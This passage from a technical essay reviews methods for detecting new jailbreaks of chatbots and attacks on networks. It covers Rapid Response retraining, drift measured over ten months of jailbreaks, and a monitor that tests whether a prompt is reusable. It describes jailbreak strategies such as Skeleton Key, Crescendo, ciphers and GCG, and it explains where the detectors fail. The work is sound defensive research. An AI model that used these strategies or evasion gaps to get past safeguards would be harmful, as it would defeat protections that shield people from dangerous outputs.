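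The new classifier's usefulness also depends on which connections reach it. The artificial-anomaly model that Fan, Miller and colleagues trained without attacks flagged only 1.3% of probes. If it flagged a new kind of probe at the same rate and passed on only anomalies, the new classifier would receive about one in 75 of the attack's connections, and it could only identify attacks that had already raised an alarm. If the new classifier also received connections labelled normal, it could catch the rest, but its false alarms would add to the old model's. Fan and Stolfo tested several sets of decision rules, so this part of the design can be adjusted.

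Both papers present the attached classifier as temporary. Lee and colleagues accept that it may miss some examples of the new attack, and Fan and Stolfo expect a defender to replace the combination with a better single model when time allows. A defender can therefore use a specialist for the first few weeks without committing to a specialist ensemble.

### Grouping unfamiliar inputs into a candidate class

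The attached classifier needs examples that someone has already recognised as a new attack. In *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009) try to find new classes before anyone has labelled them. Their intended applications are intrusion detection and problems such as card fraud, where the correct labels arrive only when customers report a theft.

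The ECSMiner system divides incoming data into chunks of equal size. Once a chunk has labels, the system trains one model on it, and an ensemble of these models classifies new inputs by majority vote. To keep the ensemble at a fixed size, the system tests all the models on the latest labelled chunk and discards the one with the most errors. Each model specialises in a period of time rather than a kind of attack, so ECSMiner isn't a specialist ensemble in the sense used so far.

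When an input lies far from all the training data, the system can put it in a buffer instead of classifying it at once. One strange input could be noise, so the system waits to see whether similar ones arrive. It measures similarity with the average distance from an input *x* to its *q* nearest neighbours in a class *c*:

*D*(*x*, *c*) = (1/*q*) × (sum of the distances from *x* to those *q* neighbours).

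Members of a new class should be close to one another and far from every existing class. For example, if *q* is 5, a buffered input might be an average distance of 0.1 from the five nearest buffered inputs and 0.6 from the five nearest members of any known class. When enough buffered inputs fit this pattern, the system declares a new class.

Masud and colleagues limit how long the system may wait before it decides. If labels arrive 1,000 inputs late and the system has to decide within 400 inputs, it could report a new class at least 600 inputs before the first label for that class arrives. The limit has to be shorter than the labelling delay, because otherwise the defender could just wait for the labels.

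Even a short wait makes this method hard to use for blocking prompts, because a chatbot can't delay its answer until a few hundred other people have written in. The method is more useful for finding groups of similar inputs for analysts to examine. A group may not be an attack. If a company advertised its chatbot as a way to summarise contracts, prompts like H from the three-feature example could form a tight new cluster. If an attacker makes only a few attempts, or makes each one different, those attempts may never form a cluster.

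### Training on one example of a jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender can learn from very few examples of a new jailbreak. They assumed the defender can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it, for instance because a careful check is too slow to run during the conversation. The defender then has one or more successful jailbreaks to learn from.

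The method first uses a language model to turn each observed jailbreak into many examples. The model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes new prompts that use the same strategy to make other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 such prompts for each of six strategies. They tested the updated defences on new prompts that used the same strategies, and on variants that were not in the training data.

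| Strategy | Version used in training | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or character codes | Morse code |
| Crescendo, which leads up to a request over several turns | Ordinary text | Text in Base64 or with letters swapped for similar symbols |
| Skeleton Key, which asks for a warning instead of a refusal | That instruction alone | An added instruction to begin by agreeing |
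| Many-shot, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Fewer examples | More examples |
| ReNeLLM, which hides a request in another task | Completing a table or a program | Completing a paragraph |
| PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request | Rewritten text | Added misspellings, translated words and random characters |

Two of the defences resemble the two designs. The first blocked a prompt if it matched any of a large set of text patterns, so it was an any-alarm ensemble of up to several thousand very narrow specialists. A language model tried to write a pattern for every observed and generated jailbreak, with up to five attempts at each, and checked it against a fixed collection of benign prompts. The second defence retrained Llama Guard 2, a single classifier, on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and an equal number of benign prompts.

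Retraining the classifier on one example of each attack strategy reduced the attacks' success rate by 99.6% for those strategies and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. These are relative reductions, not detection rates, so if half the attacks had succeeded before the update, about 0.2% of attacks using the same strategies and 3.2% of the variants would succeed after it. The patterns reduced success on the same strategies by a factor of more than 15, but they lost considerably more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did. For example, a pattern that matches strings of character codes would not be expected to match Morse code.

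Most of the benefit to the classifier came from the generated examples. Without them, the average attack success rate across both test sets was 12%, and with 1,000 generated attempts per strategy it was about 1.3%. For the patterns, the generated examples roughly halved the attack success rate. The classifier generally did better when a more capable model wrote the examples, though not every increase in capability helped.

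This is good evidence that retraining on varied examples helps with mild variants, but the test doesn't show what happens with a new strategy, because the classifier had trained on one version of each of the six strategies. It had also trained on coded text from the cipher attacks before it was tested on the coded version of Crescendo. Measuring how much retraining on one strategy helps with another would have required leaving a whole strategy out of the training data.

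#### The effect on benign prompts

All five defences in the study increased refusals of ordinary prompts, but Peng and colleagues describe the increase for the retrained classifier as minimal. They had set its threshold to keep the system's refusal rate on the training data unchanged, so the improvement didn't come simply from a lower threshold.

The test was fairly easy, however. The benign prompts and the benign training examples both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have improved partly by adapting to WildChat. Filters had also removed inappropriate content from the collection, probably including many of the harmless prompts most likely to cause false alarms, such as violent fiction.

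Errors in the generated examples could cause other false alarms. In one case, the language model was supposed to write a jailbreak asking how to make a bomb from household items, but it wrote a prompt asking how to build a device that would warn a community about an emergency. The method still adds such prompts to the training data as attacks, and enough of them could teach a classifier to flag ordinary questions about emergency planning.

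#### When a fast response is still too late

Rapid response suits attacks that do little harm each time, because the defender can learn from the first few before the damage adds up. It offers much less protection if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues suggest paying people to report jailbreaks, which may reveal some of them before a malicious user finds them. They also warn that attackers who know how a response system works may design attacks to evade it.

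### Ten months of jailbreaks

A detector can also go out of date gradually, with no single attack that prompts the defender to act. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. Each jailbreak is a reusable text to which a user can attach any harmful request.

One general detector was Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, tuned on the first month of data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it at first missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. Nine months later it missed 5.5%. A provider that checked the detector only at launch would not have known about this 27-fold increase in the miss rate.

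The change over time is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 texts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten a day, favoring texts with many votes or fast-growing vote counts. Popular older jailbreaks stayed in the later samples, so the detector probably missed more than 5.5% of the newer ones. Real users may also have changed jailbreaks more or less often than the votes suggest.

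#### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Having people label every prompt for weekly retraining would be far too expensive for a large service, so Piet and colleagues had people label only the first month's prompts and let the detector label the rest. Each week, they added that week's prompts and the detector's labels to all the earlier data, retrained the detector and used it for the following week.

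| Detector | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A slightly changed jailbreak still resembled the old ones enough for the detector to label it an attack. Training on that example helped the detector recognise the next small change.

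The method needs enough human-labelled data to start with. When people labelled only the first week, the detector retrained weekly on its own labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. With monthly retraining it caught 95.6%, almost the same as the 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained. A detector retrained monthly on human labels still caught 99.8%. Piet and colleagues ran these smaller experiments only once, so differences of a percentage point or less may be due to chance.

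A bigger danger is an attack that the detector labels as benign. If the general detector in the three-feature example labelled its own training data, it would label U2, the very long prompt, as benign and then train on it as an example of harmless use. Retraining could then make the gap harder to close. An attacker could cause this deliberately, but Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers don't know about the detector.

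The self-labelling detector caught nearly all the jailbreaks that people had written, but only 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of GCG prompts. AutoDAN and GCG jailbreaks are generated automatically, and the detector's data included neither kind.

#### Testing what a suspicious prompt can do

To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests the effect of a prompt, without needing examples of jailbreaks to train on. It works in three steps:

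1. A moderation tool checks the protected model's answer, and the monitor continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. The monitor attaches ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, to what remains. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak.

The last step distinguishes a reusable jailbreak from a prompt that produced one harmful answer for some other reason. For example, a long story about violence might lead to a violent answer whatever request the monitor attaches to it. All ten answers would then contain the same kind of harm, so the monitor would not report a jailbreak.

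| Attack | Self-labelling detector | Monitor | Monitor, counting only attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 9% | 40% | 51% |
| GCG | 12% | 59% | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 99.8% | 81.5% | 95.9% |

In the last row, both detectors have a false alarm rate of 1%. The monitor does worse there but catches four to five times as many of the unfamiliar attacks. It still misses many, mainly because the second step often fails when part of the prompt is nonsense. A prompt written for only one harmful request would also get past it, since the remaining text wouldn't work with the other ten.

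The monitor can't prevent the first harmful answer, because it can't start without that answer. It also uses too much computation to run in full on every prompt. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to alert analysts, who could then add the new jailbreak to the detector's training data. When they used it to relabel everything the detector had passed, detection rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%. On a dataset of this size, that is about four more jailbreaks and 20 more false alarms. The gain is small because the dataset contains few attacks that the detector would miss.

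Both parts of the system rely on a person or a tool recognising harm. If a new attack leads to an answer that the moderation tool classifies as harmless, the monitor stops at the first step and the detector labels the prompt as benign. Neither a new specialist nor retraining can help until a person notices the attack in some other way.

### Upkeep and forgetting

Adding a specialist under an any-alarm rule can't reduce detection of known attacks, because the existing detectors keep the same thresholds and give the same scores. However, each addition can only raise the total false alarm rate, as happened when three specialists were added to MoJE.

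Maintenance work also grows with the number of specialists. Each one has its own training data and threshold, and a change in ordinary use can affect many of them at once. If people start pasting in much longer documents, for example, the defender has to recheck every specialist for false alarms. With a general detector, the defender can add the new documents to the benign examples and retrain once.

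A defender could limit this work by retiring specialists whose attacks have disappeared, but old attacks can return. In ECSMiner, Masud and colleagues count a class as known only if at least one model in the current ensemble has trained on it. If an attack stops for several months, models trained on it may do no better than the others on recent data, and the system may discard them one by one. If the attack then returns, the ensemble treats it as new again, even though no individual model has changed.

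If a defender tunes a general detector's neural network only on a new attack, the changes may undo what the network had learned about older ones. Replacing some of the examples in the MTK detector had a similar effect in Tehabsim and colleagues' test on Mistral. Peng and colleagues tested their retrained classifier only on the six strategies and on benign prompts, so their results don't show whether it became worse at detecting other attacks.

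The usual protection is to keep the old examples and include them in every retraining. Piet and colleagues did this, and it worked for ten months, but the training set grew every week. When they tried to save computation by retraining on only the half of the data that the detector classified least confidently, detection at a false alarm rate of 1% fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% for the detector trained only once. The confidently classified examples were apparently still needed to keep the decision boundary in place.

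A specialist trains faster than a full detector, but how much that matters depends on the size of the model and its data. Weeks of retraining were a serious obstacle for network defenders in 2001. Piet and colleagues could retrain their whole detector every week on one graphics processor, though with only about 23,500 prompts in total. For a detector that small, a retrained classifier's better generalisation probably matters more than the hours a specialist would save. A defender with a much larger detector can add a specialist first and include its examples in the next full retraining.

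Before removing the specialist, the defender should compare the old and new systems on stored examples of every known attack, at the same false alarm rate. The defender should measure the detection rate for each attack separately, because in an average, a large gain on the new attack could hide a complete failure to detect an older one.
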